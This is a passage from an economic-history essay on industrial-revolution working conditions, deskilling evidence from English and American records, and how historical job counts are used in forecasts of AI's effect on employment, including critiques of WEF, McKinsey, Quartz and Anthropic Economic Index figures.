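The reply also holds only if workers had a reasonable alternative. In 1790 many women still did, because hand spinning survived in wool and flax. A water-frame worker's pay that year bought about 2.4 times as much as a hand spinner's per week, and about 1.6 times as much per hour. Some women presumably thought that was enough. But remote mills could not find enough workers nearby. Samuel Greg, who built Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire in 1784, brought in children from workhouses around the country and gave them food, clothes and lodging but no wages (You and Tertzakian). The nearest village had only about 420 people, so the shortage does not prove that adults disliked the work. Still, the workhouse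 children had not accepted the conditions in return for pay.

By 1830 a hand spinner's weekly earnings bought less than half a basket. A woman who left hand spinning for a mill was surely better off than if she had stayed, but her choice doesn't show that she preferred the mill to hand spinning as it had been in 1770, before machines drove down what it paid. In much of southern England, women had no mill to go to.

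The comparison with 1770 is closer than Thompson's admirers might expect. By Schneider's figures, the mill worker of 1830 worked 21 more hours a week than the hand spinner of 1770 and could buy 2.3 more baskets. For each extra hour, she earned more than four times what the spinner had earned per hour. Many poor women might have accepted those terms, even with the overseer and the dust. But they could not choose to work 48 hours at the mill's rate of pay, because the owner set the hours for everyone.

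Workers did not know all the risks either, and could hardly have demanded extra pay for those they did not know about. Doctors complained about the air in the mills as early as 1796, but they did not name the lung disease that cotton dust causes until the early twentieth century. Schneider also points to high turnover as a sign that wages may not have made up for the conditions, though some workers must have left for better-paid jobs or for the harvest.

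The reply is most convincing for the mule operatives. They had high pay, secure jobs and considerable control over their work, and many had other trades open to them. It is least convincing for children, whose parents or parish decided for them. Women in the mills fall somewhere between. Many wanted the wages without the long hours, and supported the campaign for a ten-hour day, which Parliament granted to women and young people in 1847.

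## Whether machines lowered the skill of work

None of Schneider's eight indicators of job quality measures skill, although the loss of skill is one of the oldest complaints against machinery. Historians call this loss deskilling, but people use the word for three different changes. A task can become simpler, as when a machine stitches a seam that a shoemaker used to sew by hand. A skilled trade can shrink, as when shoe factories take the shoemakers' customers. Or the average job in the economy can require less skill than before.

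Tasks can become simpler and a trade can shrink while the average job needs more skill. This table shows an imaginary economy of 100 workers before and after shoe factories arrive.

| Occupation | Skilled? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoemakers | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Shoe factory operatives | No | 0 | 18 |
| Farm labourers | No | 60 | 40 |
| Clerks, mechanics and other skilled workers | Yes | 30 | 40 |
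| Skilled share of all workers | | 40% | 42% |

Workers who each repeat one simple operation now make most shoes, and four fifths of the shoemakers' jobs have disappeared. The skilled share of workers in shoemaking has fallen from 100 to 10 per cent, but the share in the whole economy has risen slightly because there are fewer farm labourers and more clerks and mechanics.

### English job titles, 1550–1850

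The longest series on the skill of English workers comes from the marriage, baptism and burial registers of 26 parishes. De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015), in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, took the job titles of over 30,000 men from these registers. They sorted the titles into four skill levels using HISCLASS, a scheme that grades historical occupations by the education and training the work needed. About 20 per cent of the men were unskilled until 1700, and 39 per cent were in 1800–50.

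Machines can't explain most of this rise, because much of it came too early. After allowing for differences between parishes, de Pleijt and Weisdorf estimate that a man's chance of being unskilled rose by 9 percentage points between 1550–99 and 1700–49, and by another 11 points by 1800–50. In the eight largest parishes with records for the whole period, the rise was 22 points, and 20 of those came by 1700–49, before the spinning jenny was invented.

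The unskilled share also rose most where there was little machinery. Over the three centuries it rose by 30 percentage points in farming parishes. In Gainsborough in Lincolnshire, for example, land passed into fewer hands, leaving fewer smallholders and more hired labourers. In industrial parishes the share rose by 5 points, which is too small to rule out chance. In Lancashire it was 11 per cent around 1725 and 10 per cent around 1812, while in neighbouring Cheshire it doubled from 17 to 34 per cent. Most weavers in Lancashire still worked by hand in 1812, so its figures don't show what the power loom did.

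De Pleijt and Weisdorf also found a modest rise in the share of highly trained craftsmen, such as joiners, turners and machine assemblers. Joel Mokyr has argued that Britain needed such men to industrialize. But there were too few to offset the decline in the share of weavers, tanners and smiths.

Job titles are an imperfect measure of skill. HISCLASS gives a weaver the same grade in 1600 and 1840, so the series can show a change in the mix of jobs but not whether a task became simpler or harder. It also grades every "labourer" as unskilled, although some labourers knew a great deal. But when de Pleijt and Weisdorf combined the unskilled and lower-skilled groups, so that the line between them no longer mattered, the combined share still rose from 50 to 63 per cent after 1700.

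Early registers are a bigger problem, because they give a job title for only 13 per cent of men in 1550–99, compared with 69 per cent in 1800–50. If clergymen at first recorded mainly the better occupations, the early workforce would look more skilled than it was. De Pleijt and Weisdorf checked this by using only years in which at least 95 per cent of the men had a title, and still found that the unskilled share rose by 22 points. National figures suggest a smaller rise, from 29 per cent in 1688 to 31 per cent around 1710 and 42 per cent in 1841, so the parish figure of 20 per cent is probably too low for the country as a whole.

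The series also covers only men, so it leaves out the hand spinners, who lost the market for their skill in drawing out an even thread.

### American workers, 1850–1910

In the United States, manufacturing lost skilled manual jobs while the economy as a whole kept them. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, Katz and Margo (2014) used census records to estimate the share of workers in each kind of job. They added estimates for children and enslaved people, whose work the census recorded poorly or not at all.

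| Kind of work | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 3% | 12% | 7% | 20% |
| Skilled manual | 39% | 23% | 12% | 12% |
| Operatives, labourers and servants | 58% | 65% | 29% | 38% |
| Farmers | – | – | 24% | 17% |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 29% | 14% |

Katz and Margo describe manufacturing as "hollowed out" because it lost middle-skilled jobs and gained low- and high-skilled ones. They find that the share of low-skilled jobs across the whole economy fell from 57.5 to 51.8 per cent. Skilled manual workers kept their share of jobs partly because growing cities needed builders.

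The fall in low-skilled jobs depends on how farm labourers are classified. Katz and Margo count them as low-skilled, and farm labourers' share of the workforce halved. But a good farm labourer could plough, mow and manage horses. If farm labourers are counted as middle-skilled, the low-skilled share rises over the period, from 29 to 38 per cent. English farming had changed in the opposite way, with labourers replacing smallholders. In both countries, the trend in average skill depends heavily on changes in farming, so it is weak evidence about the effect of factory machines.

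### The same product made by hand and by machine

A study ordered by the US Congress in 1894 gives a more direct comparison. Government agents under Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, investigated 672 products, 626 of them manufactured. For each one, they found a producer who used the old hand method and a factory that used the newest machines. They recorded every task in order, who did it, how long it took, and what tools and power it used. The study, *Hand and Machine Labor*, was published in 1899, but it was too complicated for statisticians to summarize. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitized the data in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*.

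One of the products was 100 pairs of men's lace shoes. Making them took 72 different tasks by hand and 173 in the factory, 80 of which used steam power. The hand shoemaker spent 54 minutes a pair carving lasts, the wooden forms on which he shaped the shoes. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs.

On average, a factory needed about a seventh of the labour time that the hand method took. In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) compared operations that existed under both methods and found that factory workers did them in 17 per cent of the time that hand workers took. They attribute only a quarter to a third of the gain to steam and water power. Factories also made goods in much larger batches and divided the work more finely, so people worked faster even at operations without power.

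About a third of the factory tasks had no equivalent in hand production. Engineers and the firemen who fed the boilers did 15 per cent of these new tasks, and about 20 per cent involved supervising, inspecting or packing. New tasks took 16 per cent of factory time, while the hand tasks that factories dropped had taken only 3 per cent of hand time. Atack and colleagues conclude that the new tasks increased the demand for labour. But these are percentages of very different totals. If a product took 100 hours by hand and 14 in a factory, the dropped tasks had taken 3 hours and the new ones took about 2.2. On this rough calculation, each product needed slightly less work on new tasks than it had needed on the dropped ones, so any growth in jobs had to come from selling more.

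In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) graded the study's 1,703 job titles by skill and compared who did 4,398 matched operations. The table shows skilled workers' average share of the time.

| Operations | Skilled share by hand | Skilled share in the factory | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With steam or water power in the factory | 44% | 8% | 36 |
| Without power in the factory | 43% | 18% | 25 |
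| All | 44% | 13% | 31 |

Skilled workers lost much of their part in production even in factories that used no power. The difference between the first two rows can't be taken as the effect of power, because factory owners chose which operations to mechanize. To address this, Atack and colleagues used the words that described each hand task. By the 1890s engineers had machines for "cutting" and "sewing" but not for "overseeing" or "finishing", regardless of what a particular owner preferred. From this contrast between tasks, Atack and colleagues estimate that powered machinery accounts for about 16 per cent of the deskilling.

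The division of labour seems to have mattered much more. The average worker did 49 per cent of the operations in a hand workshop and 9 per cent in a factory. When Atack and colleagues added the division of labour to their analysis, it accounted for 46 per cent of the deskilling and power for only 8 per cent. They do not claim that the 46 per cent is causal. Machinery and the division of labour are also hard to separate, because an owner who installed a machine for one operation had a good reason to give somebody that operation alone. The 16 per cent may therefore understate the effect of machinery.

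The study probably exaggerates the loss of skill in manufacturing as a whole. Its agents looked for the most advanced factories, and for most hand methods they had to rely on old records or people's memories. The table also gives a two-minute operation the same weight as a two-hour one. When operations are weighted by time, the skilled share falls from 37 to 16 per cent. The comparison covers only operations that existed under both methods, so it leaves out engineers' new work and nearly all office work.

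### When machines began to favour skilled workers

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in 1998 that new machinery in American manufacturing began to favour skilled workers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They linked the change to electricity and continuous-process production, in which materials flow through a plant with little handling. Atack and colleagues cite research that dates the turning point to around 1890.

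Katz and Margo explain a model in which skilled workers install and maintain the machines and less skilled workers run them. The factories that replaced workshops needed many operators for each mechanic. Continuous-process plants needed far fewer operators, and electricity eliminated many jobs hauling materials. Such changes can raise skilled workers' share of jobs without giving more of them work. Suppose a factory has 2 mechanics and 20 operators, and a new process reduces the number of operators it needs to 4. The mechanics' share of the workforce rises from 9 to 33 per cent, although the factory still employs only 2.

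The turning point applies mainly to manual work in factories. Katz and Margo find that white-collar pay was already rising modestly relative to labourers' pay between 1820 and 1880, even as the number of white-collar workers grew. The change after 1890 also didn't help the old craftsmen much, because employers at electrified plants wanted workers with more schooling.

### What the power-loom weavers learned

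The best evidence against deskilling comes from weavers in American cotton mills. Bessen writes that a new weaver might keep a power loom running only 20 per cent of the time, because she was slow to restart it after a thread broke, caused faults herself and noticed others too late. On a loom that could weave 4 yards an hour, she would produce 0.8 yards, while a weaver who kept it running 75 per cent of the time would produce 3 yards. Bessen concludes that much of the labour saved in nineteenth-century weaving came from what weavers learned, and not directly from new inventions.

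In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, Bessen used records of individual weavers to argue that machines made some skills useless and the remaining ones more valuable. This makes sense because automation let each weaver mind more looms. If a loom stops four times an hour, a weaver who learns to restart it 30 seconds faster saves 2 minutes an hour with one loom and 14 minutes with seven.

Mill owners in Lowell, Massachusetts, changed whom they hired as weaving skill became more important. In 1842 they began giving weavers more than two looms each. Until then they had relied on young women from New England farms, most of whom could read but did not stay long. Afterwards they hired more local people, including Irish immigrants and others who could not read. In *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, Bessen (2003) found that literate weavers learned faster, but local weavers stayed longer,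 so they had more time to use what they learned. A historian who measured skill by literacy would conclude that skill in Lowell fell just when weaving skill was becoming more valuable.

Schooling is also a poor measure of later factory skills. VoxEU's *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers* reports that craftsmen in the 1950s had about as much formal education as other production workers but earned considerably more, probably because of what they had learned on the job.

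Some of the operatives in the *Hand and Machine Labor* study must also have been more skilled than their job titles suggest. Atack and colleagues quote a 1912 account of a man holding a half-made shoe against a fast-moving blade that trimmed the leather. The work took "skill and close attention", because a small slip would ruin the shoe.

Bessen gives convincing evidence that power-loom weavers were skilled workers, but this evidence is harder to extend to other trades. Plain hand weaving had been fairly easy to learn, so there was less skill to lose than in shoemaking, where one person had known how to make a whole shoe. A power-loom weaver's skill was also of little use outside a mill, whereas a shoemaker could set up his own shop.

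Steam engines created skilled work as well, since somebody had to install and repair them. In *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution* (2020), de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Weisdorf found that English counties with more steam engines in 1800 had a larger share of skilled workers. They used the location of coal-bearing rock to argue that the engines were the cause. However, the engines also seem to have reduced literacy and school attendance.

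American evidence on steam is more mixed. Katz and Margo found that steam-powered factories employed relatively more women and children, which they treat as a rough sign of less skilled work. Among factories of the same size, however, those with steam employed slightly fewer women and children, perhaps because they needed mechanics. But one sewing machine factory with 57 workers needed only three machinists to make the dies and maintain the machinery. They earned $2.50 a day, among the highest wages there.

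### What a lost skill costs its holder

A headcount doesn't show which skills disappeared or which new ones emerged. The number of English bootmakers hardly changed while machinists and riveters replaced most of the people who could make a whole shoe. A weaver counts as one worker both in her first week and five years later, when she can run several looms. Many American blacksmiths who had made ploughs and rakes turned to repairs when factories undersold them, but they would still be counted as blacksmiths.

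A skill is a long-term investment for the worker. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, found that skill at particular tasks is an important source of wage growth for modern workers. Workers can use some of that skill in a new occupation because they tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and the longer they have worked, the more similar the new occupation usually is. Experienced workers therefore have the most to lose when a machine takes over a whole group of related tasks. Handloom weavers were in this position after machines took over spinning.

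Suppose a shoemaker of 45 earns 15 shillings a week and could earn 10 as a labourer. If his skill becomes worthless, he loses a third of his pay, and he has few working years left to make a new apprenticeship worthwhile. In the imaginary economy of 100 workers, up to eight shoemakers suffer this loss even as the skilled share rises, because the new clerks and mechanics may not be former shoemakers.

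Younger workers could gain from the same change. Atack and colleagues point out that someone entering an American factory in the 1890s needed to master only one or two tasks and could often learn them quickly on the job. That opened manufacturing to people who could not afford years of training at low pay, including many immigrants, but it did not help craftsmen who had already completed that training.

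## How historical job counts enter AI forecasts

Forecasters who use history to predict how AI will affect work mostly start from job counts and seldom mention skill, hours or control. *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, an April 2026 article in the business news outlet Quartz, uses American farming, electric power, cash machines and personal computers as examples. The consulting firm McKinsey expects that in the long run "creation will triumph over destruction". Schneider and Vipond found similar statements in popular books and official reports. In 2017, for example, a British commission on the future of work called the past the best guide to the future but covered technological and economic history since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs.

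The economist David Ricardo made the same kind of inference in 1819, when he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think spinning machines had helped persuade him, because cheap yarn had created so much work for weavers. By 1821 weavers' pay had collapsed, and Ricardo added a chapter to his main book explaining that he had changed his mind. Nobody knows exactly why, and in Joel Mokyr's reading of the chapter, Ricardo still expected the demand for labour to rise in the long run.

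### From past machines to AI

Getting from a historical headcount to a forecast about AI takes several steps, and each step needs an assumption.

| Step in the argument | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Employment rose after machines arrived | The starting count includes everyone whose work the machines took over |
| The machines caused the rise | Employment would have grown less without them |
| New technology always has this effect | The examples are typical, and their dates do not leave out the losses |
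| AI will have the same effect | People will still do enough kinds of work better or more cheaply than AI |
| Workers will therefore be all right | Displaced workers can get the new jobs, and those jobs are as good as the old ones |

McKinsey estimates that the personal computer has created 15.8 million net new American jobs since 1980, but that figure depends heavily on which jobs it assumes the computer caused. About 90 per cent of them are in occupations that use computers outside the computer industry, such as financial analysts, inventory managers and call-centre workers. Firms employed financial analysts before 1980, and a growing economy would have needed more of them even without the computer.

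Quartz's examples only weakly support a claim about every wave of automation. Its figures for cash machines end in 2004, before the number of bank tellers fell sharply. It describes how fast American factories switched to electricity, but its evidence on jobs comes from Sweden, where a study found that electrification created work for people with only a primary education and caused no mass layoffs. None of its four examples includes counts of both the jobs the technology created and the jobs it destroyed, which Quartz would need to support its headline.

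The article is more careful about AI. It points out that earlier machines took over limited tasks and left judgement and creativity to people, so displaced workers had other work to move into. AI can do some of that work too. If cheaper legal advice leads customers to buy three times as much, lawyers gain only if people, rather than AI, do the extra work. Ricardo described the extreme case in an 1821 letter, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. No earlier machine came close to that, so past headcounts cannot show how close AI will get.

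### The 60 per cent figure

One popular statistic seems to show directly that technology creates new kinds of work. It appears in the investment firm Apollo's chart *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist in 1940* (2024). The chart draws on *New Frontiers* (2024), in which Autor, Chin and colleagues estimated that roughly 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 held job titles, a much narrower category than occupations, that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940.

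The bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Its staff look up each description in an index of about 30,000 titles, which they group into several hundred occupations. When staff repeatedly find a title that is not in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index to find new titles, leaving out any that only reworded an old one. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because the index already had "software developer".

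The index doesn't record how many people hold each title, so the researchers estimated this by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by the share of its titles that were new. If an occupation has a million workers and 100 titles, 60 of them new, this method puts 600,000 people in new work. But if 900,000 of those workers held the old titles, only 100,000 would be in new work. The researchers checked the method against the 1940 census, which preserves people's own descriptions of their jobs. Occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the difference was smaller than the method implies, and the researchers call their results approximate.

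Even a precise figure would not measure how many jobs technology created. Some new titles come from technology, such as airplane designer (1950) and wind turbine technician (2010). Others, such as tattooer (1950), hypnotherapist (1980) and sommelier (2010), reflect changes in taste and income. A title can also be much newer than the work it describes. Orville and Wilbur Wright described themselves as aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, forty years before "airplane designer" entered the index, and restaurants employed wine waiters long before "sommelier" entered it in 2010.

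The figure also does not show how much work has disappeared. Autor and colleagues warn that the index cannot measure this, because the bureau does not systematically remove titles that have died out. The 60 per cent also does not mean that most of the old work has gone. American employment rose from about 47 million in 1940 to about 156 million in 2018. If 40 per cent of workers in 2018 held titles that existed in 1940, that is about 62 million people, more than the total employed in 1940.

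The rest of the study gives little support to the idea that automation itself creates jobs. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of what each occupation produces and of the tasks its workers do. A 1999 patent for repairing fingernails resembled what beauty workers produce, while a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine resembled the tasks of mail handlers. Inventions that improved or extended an occupation's product led to new job titles and more employment, while those that took over workers' tasks reduced employment and led to no new titles. The harm to employment from automation seems to have grown since 1980 without a matching increase in the benefit from the other inventions, though the researchers say their measures are too rough to settle this.

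### The World Economic Forum's 89 million jobs

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) projects that employers will create 217 million jobs by 2032 and eliminate 128 million, a net gain of 89 million. When the report came out on 3 December 2026, *WEF* (2026), a story from the German news agency dpa-AFX, attributed the whole net gain to the upheaval from AI.

That is factually wrong, because the 89 million is the combined effect of five broad trends, including technology, demographic change, and climate and energy. The Forum puts AI's net contribution at 0.4 million, less than half a per cent of the total. It expects growing working-age populations to add 11.2 million jobs. Population growth similarly accounts for most of the rise in British employment after 1760. Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) reported the result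 correctly, putting AI's net effect close to zero.

AI's contribution may not even be positive. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), the Forum expects AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million. If employers have underestimated displacement by only 5 per cent, the net gain of 0.4 million becomes a loss of about half a million.

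These numbers are scaled up from employers' expectations. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, explains the method. The Forum asked large employers, aiming for those with at least 500 staff, which roles they expected to grow or shrink and by how much. It then multiplied the average expected change in each role by an international estimate of how many employees do that kind of work. If supermarket chains expect to employ 10 per cent fewer cashiers, the calculation also removes 10 per cent of the cashiers in small shops. A large firm may also expect to grow by taking customers from small ones, and the calculation would then apply that growth to the small firms too.

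The 2025 results covered 1.18 billion of the world's estimated 2.76 billion employees and left out informal work. The new edition describes the 89 million jobs as 6 per cent of today's total employment, which implies a total of about 1.5 billion. The world has more than 3 billion workers, so the percentage must refer only to the jobs the projection covers.

The new report also has discouraging results for displaced workers. Of the roles most similar to a declining role, 44 per cent are declining too, and about six in ten routes from a declining role to a growing one lead into a different family of jobs. Employers expect the largest losses among cashiers and stock clerks and the largest gains among farm workers, builders and nurses, but the new jobs may be in different countries from the lost ones.

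### The argument from slow diffusion

The Economist makes a better historical argument than most because it gives a reason why past machines did not cause mass unemployment. It says new technologies have always spread too slowly to do so. It cites the economist Robert Gordon, who found that since 1300, income per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown by more than about 2.5 per cent a year. Countries that grew faster were catching up with a richer one. Farm work took generations to shrink even after the tractor was invented. In the mid-twentieth century, American workers moved between industries and occupations at rates that reached at least twice today's, and many people remember those years fondly.

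If AI were about to break this pattern, the magazine would expect American growth above Gordon's 2.5 per cent, weak wages, a jump in profits and heavy job losses in many industries. It thinks a recession would reveal the damage, because almost all of America's lost routine jobs disappeared in recessions.

Machines ended hand spinning, which had employed about 8 per cent of the population, even though British output per worker was growing by less than 0.4 per cent a year. An economist in 1810 who was waiting for growth above 2.5 per cent would have had no warning. For example, an industry that produces 5 per cent of national output might double its output per worker in ten years, or about 7 per cent a year, while output per worker in the rest of the economy grows by 1 per cent a year. National output per worker would then grow by only about 1.3 per cent a year, but the industry would need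 half as many workers to make the same amount.

Machines could also spread quickly within a trade. George Henry Wood's estimates for British cotton, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, show how fast handloom weaving ended.

| Year | Factory workers | Handloom weavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831 | 187,000 | 240,000 | 427,000 |
| 1839 | 259,000 | 135,000 | 394,000 |
| 1847 | 277,000 | 53,000 | 330,000 |
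| 1850 | 331,000 | 40,000 | 371,000 |
| 1856 | 379,000 | 23,000 | 402,000 |
| 1862 | 452,000 | 3,000 | 455,000 |

Between 1831 and 1850 the number of handloom weavers fell by 83 per cent, or 9 per cent a year. Retirement alone, with nobody joining the trade, would have reduced it about a quarter as fast. Total employment in cotton spinning and weaving also fell, and in 1856 it was still below its 1831 level. The figures for weavers are rough (Wood gives exactly 240,000 for every year he lists from 1820 to 1831), and 1847 was a bad year for trade. But comparing only 1806 with 1862 shows total employment rising by two thirds and misses the fall in between.

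The Economist's claim is about unemployment in the whole country, and handloom weavers were only about 4 per cent of British workers. That makes the claim much less reassuring, because it could be true even if a machine ruined hundreds of thousands of people in one occupation.

AI could also spread faster than earlier machines and take on a wider range of tasks. A mill owner had to put up a building and find a stream or buy a steam engine, whereas most office workers can use AI on the computers they already have. A power loom could only weave, while a single AI model can write software, draft contracts and answer customers' questions. McKinsey gives speed and breadth as reasons automation might be more disruptive than in recent decades.

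According to CFi.CN, the employers in the new World Economic Forum survey expect to use AI in 79 per cent of roles by 2032, ten years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. American factories took thirty years, from 1900 to 1930, to raise electricity's share of their power from 10 to 80 per cent. The comparison is loose because the AI figure is a forecast, and using AI in a role is not the same as replacing the person who does it. Old methods can also survive for a long time. Schneider and Vipond point out that sailing ships lasted well into the age of steam, and that water still powered much of American manufacturing at the end of the nineteenth century. Firms will need time to reorganise their work around AI, but it may not take generations, as it did in farming. The Economist accepts that advances in AI could make today's job figures obsolete.

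### When workers share the gains

Acemoglu and Johnson use the industrial revolution to work out when workers gain from machines. They distinguish between output per worker and the output that one more worker would add. Suppose ten people pack 1,000 boxes a day, and a new machine packs the same 1,000 boxes with one attendant. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but a second attendant would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one. Higher output per worker therefore doesn't guarantee more jobs or better pay.

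Demand for workers can recover if related work expands, as handloom weaving did in the late eighteenth century when machines made yarn cheap. The power loom created no similar boom, partly because families spent too little of their budgets on clothes for cheaper cloth to free much money for other things. Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks for people do more to restore demand. They date these tasks mainly from the railways of the 1830s onwards, and think they became widespread only after about 1850, when manufacturers hired more people for design, repair and clerical work.

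Workers also need enough bargaining power to get a share of what they produce. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote. Weavers could not legally bargain as a group for much of this period, while factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire people who had quit one another's mills. Pay and conditions improved later in the century as more men got the vote and unions grew stronger.

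On this view, AI's effect depends partly on what firms and governments choose to do with it. A tool that gives an electrician the information to handle harder repairs creates new tasks, while one that only replaces a call-centre worker does not. Employers who use AI to monitor staff minute by minute would weaken workers' bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson wrote in 2024 that firms had so far used AI mostly for automation, but the study they cite dates from 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

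Their conditions are more useful than a headcount because they identify what has to happen for workers to gain, but they are harder to use for prediction. Nobody in 1820 could have predicted how many railway jobs there would be in 1850, and new tasks will help workers only if AI cannot also do them.

### The weavers and Engels' pause as warnings

Pessimists can make the same mistakes as optimists. A forecaster who uses the handloom weavers as a model for AI is generalising from a small part of the workforce, and much of the fall in weavers' pay came before the power loom spread. Acemoglu and Johnson tell the weavers' story as a warning, but they also say that Britain had no mass unemployment in these years. They repeat an older view that growing trade soon absorbed the workers displaced by spinning machines. That may be true of Lancashire, but not of the women elsewhere who spun wool and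 flax, so their account leaves out the largest group who lost work.

Engels' pause is no better as a template. It concerns the pay of people who had jobs, so it can't support a forecast of mass unemployment. Anyone who uses it to predict that AI will hold wages down for fifty years also has to assume that Britain's rapid population growth, wars and grain tariffs made little difference. The Economist quotes Crafts, who wrote that the industrial revolution is "not a template" for technology that raises productivity while sharply reducing labour's share of income, and then concludes that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented. But Crafts' remark is about how income is divided and does not show how many people were out of work. A lack of precedent also would not make mass unemployment impossible.

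Sarah O'Connor, in her June 2026 Financial Times column, thinks both sides are relying on the wrong evidence. She describes the wage and employment data from the industrial revolution as patchy and unreliable. She adds that Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect pay to behave the same way now. Those institutions were partly a response to the industrial revolution. She recommends using other evidence, including the novels of the period, to understand how people lived through the change.

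O'Connor's point about institutions is a strong objection to forecasting directly from the wage data, whether the forecast is hopeful or gloomy. The contrast between then and now is a little less sharp than she suggests. England already had poor relief, Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union today. The data are still useful for testing claims that something has never happened. O'Connor uses them this way herself when she cites Schneider's finding that hand spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children. Her objection is best read as an objection to national averages, which hide who gained and who lost.

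### Questions to ask of any such claim

This table applies six questions to Quartz's leading example, American farming, which employed 41 per cent of workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000.

| Question | Answer for the farming example |
|---|---|
| What does the figure count? | Farm workers, but not the jobs that farm machines created |
| Which people and places does it cover? | Workers in the United States only |
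| Which dates does it use? | A whole century, so almost everyone who farmed at the start had died by the end |
| What else changed? | The population nearly quadrupled, and cities and schooling grew |
| Did the people who lost work get the new jobs? | Unclear, because Quartz combines displaced workers with "their descendants" |
| Would the same thing happen with AI? | Only if AI leaves enough work for people to move into, which Quartz doubts |

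The number of self-employed and family farm workers fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000, or about 2.6 per cent a year. Retirement would have reduced it almost as fast if nobody had taken up farming. The decline is good evidence that a country can lose most of its farm jobs over several generations and still employ most people who want work, but it is poor evidence about a technology that shrinks an occupation by 9 per cent a year, or one that can also do the office work that farmers' children went into.

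## What AI labour measures count and how to design better ones

Current employment figures also leave things out. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Both figures can be right because government statisticians get them from separate surveys. They ask employers how many jobs are on their payrolls, which leaves out the self-employed, and they ask households who has work and who is looking for it. Unemployment can therefore fall because people give up looking. Neither survey shows which jobs AI ended or created, so researchers also use other evidence, including records of AI use, payrolls, government registers and employers' announcements.

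### Exposure scores and records of AI use

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and rate each task. In the widely used scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so.

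Exposure scores are easy to produce and cover nearly every occupation, but they don't show whether anybody uses AI for a task, or whether workers who use it to do the task faster keep their jobs. Handloom weavers would have had a high exposure score in 1790, because Cartwright had already invented the power loom. Yet there were more handloom weavers in 1820 than in 1806.

Anthropic's Economic Index uses records of what people do with the company's AI model, Claude. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded, about anonymised conversations from November 2025. In the March report, which used conversations from 5 to 12 February, Anthropic (2026) found that people had become slightly more likely to work with Claude on a task instead of handing it over. In about 49 per cent of jobs, people had done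 at least a quarter of the tasks with Claude.

The 49 per cent figure combines all the samples so far, so it can rise but is unlikely to fall. It also doesn't show how many workers use Claude. An occupation with 20 tasks qualifies once five of them have appeared often enough in the conversations, even if those conversations come from only one in a hundred of its workers. The data cover only the products of one company, which sells the technology it is measuring.

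A newer measure, effective AI coverage, is the share of a worker's duties that Claude could do successfully, weighted by the time each duty takes. If people use Claude for four of a job's ten tasks, those four take 60 per cent of the working week, and Claude succeeds at them 70 per cent of the time, effective coverage is 42 per cent. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the January report, lists data entry keyers and radiologists among those whose effective coverage is higher than a simple count of tasks would give, while for teachers and software developers it is lower.

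The January report also estimates deskilling. According to Business Data Solutions, tasks that people do with Claude require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. If workers stopped doing those tasks, their remaining work would be less skilled on average, so Anthropic suggests AI might, on net, deskill many jobs. Travel agents, for example, would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases.

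The size of the effect depends on the share of all working time these tasks take up. Removing them lowers the average for the remaining work from 13.2 years of education to 12.9 if they take up a fifth of that time, and to 12.4 if they take up two fifths.

This calculation assumes that people stop doing the tasks, as Anthropic states, so it is not evidence that jobs have become less skilled. It also leaves out any new tasks people take on. Years of education were a poor guide to skill in the Lowell mills, where weavers learned mostly on the job.

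### American payrolls and young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting employment. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread displacement.

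Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed groups had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with. They had only 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent. Older workers had no comparable gap.

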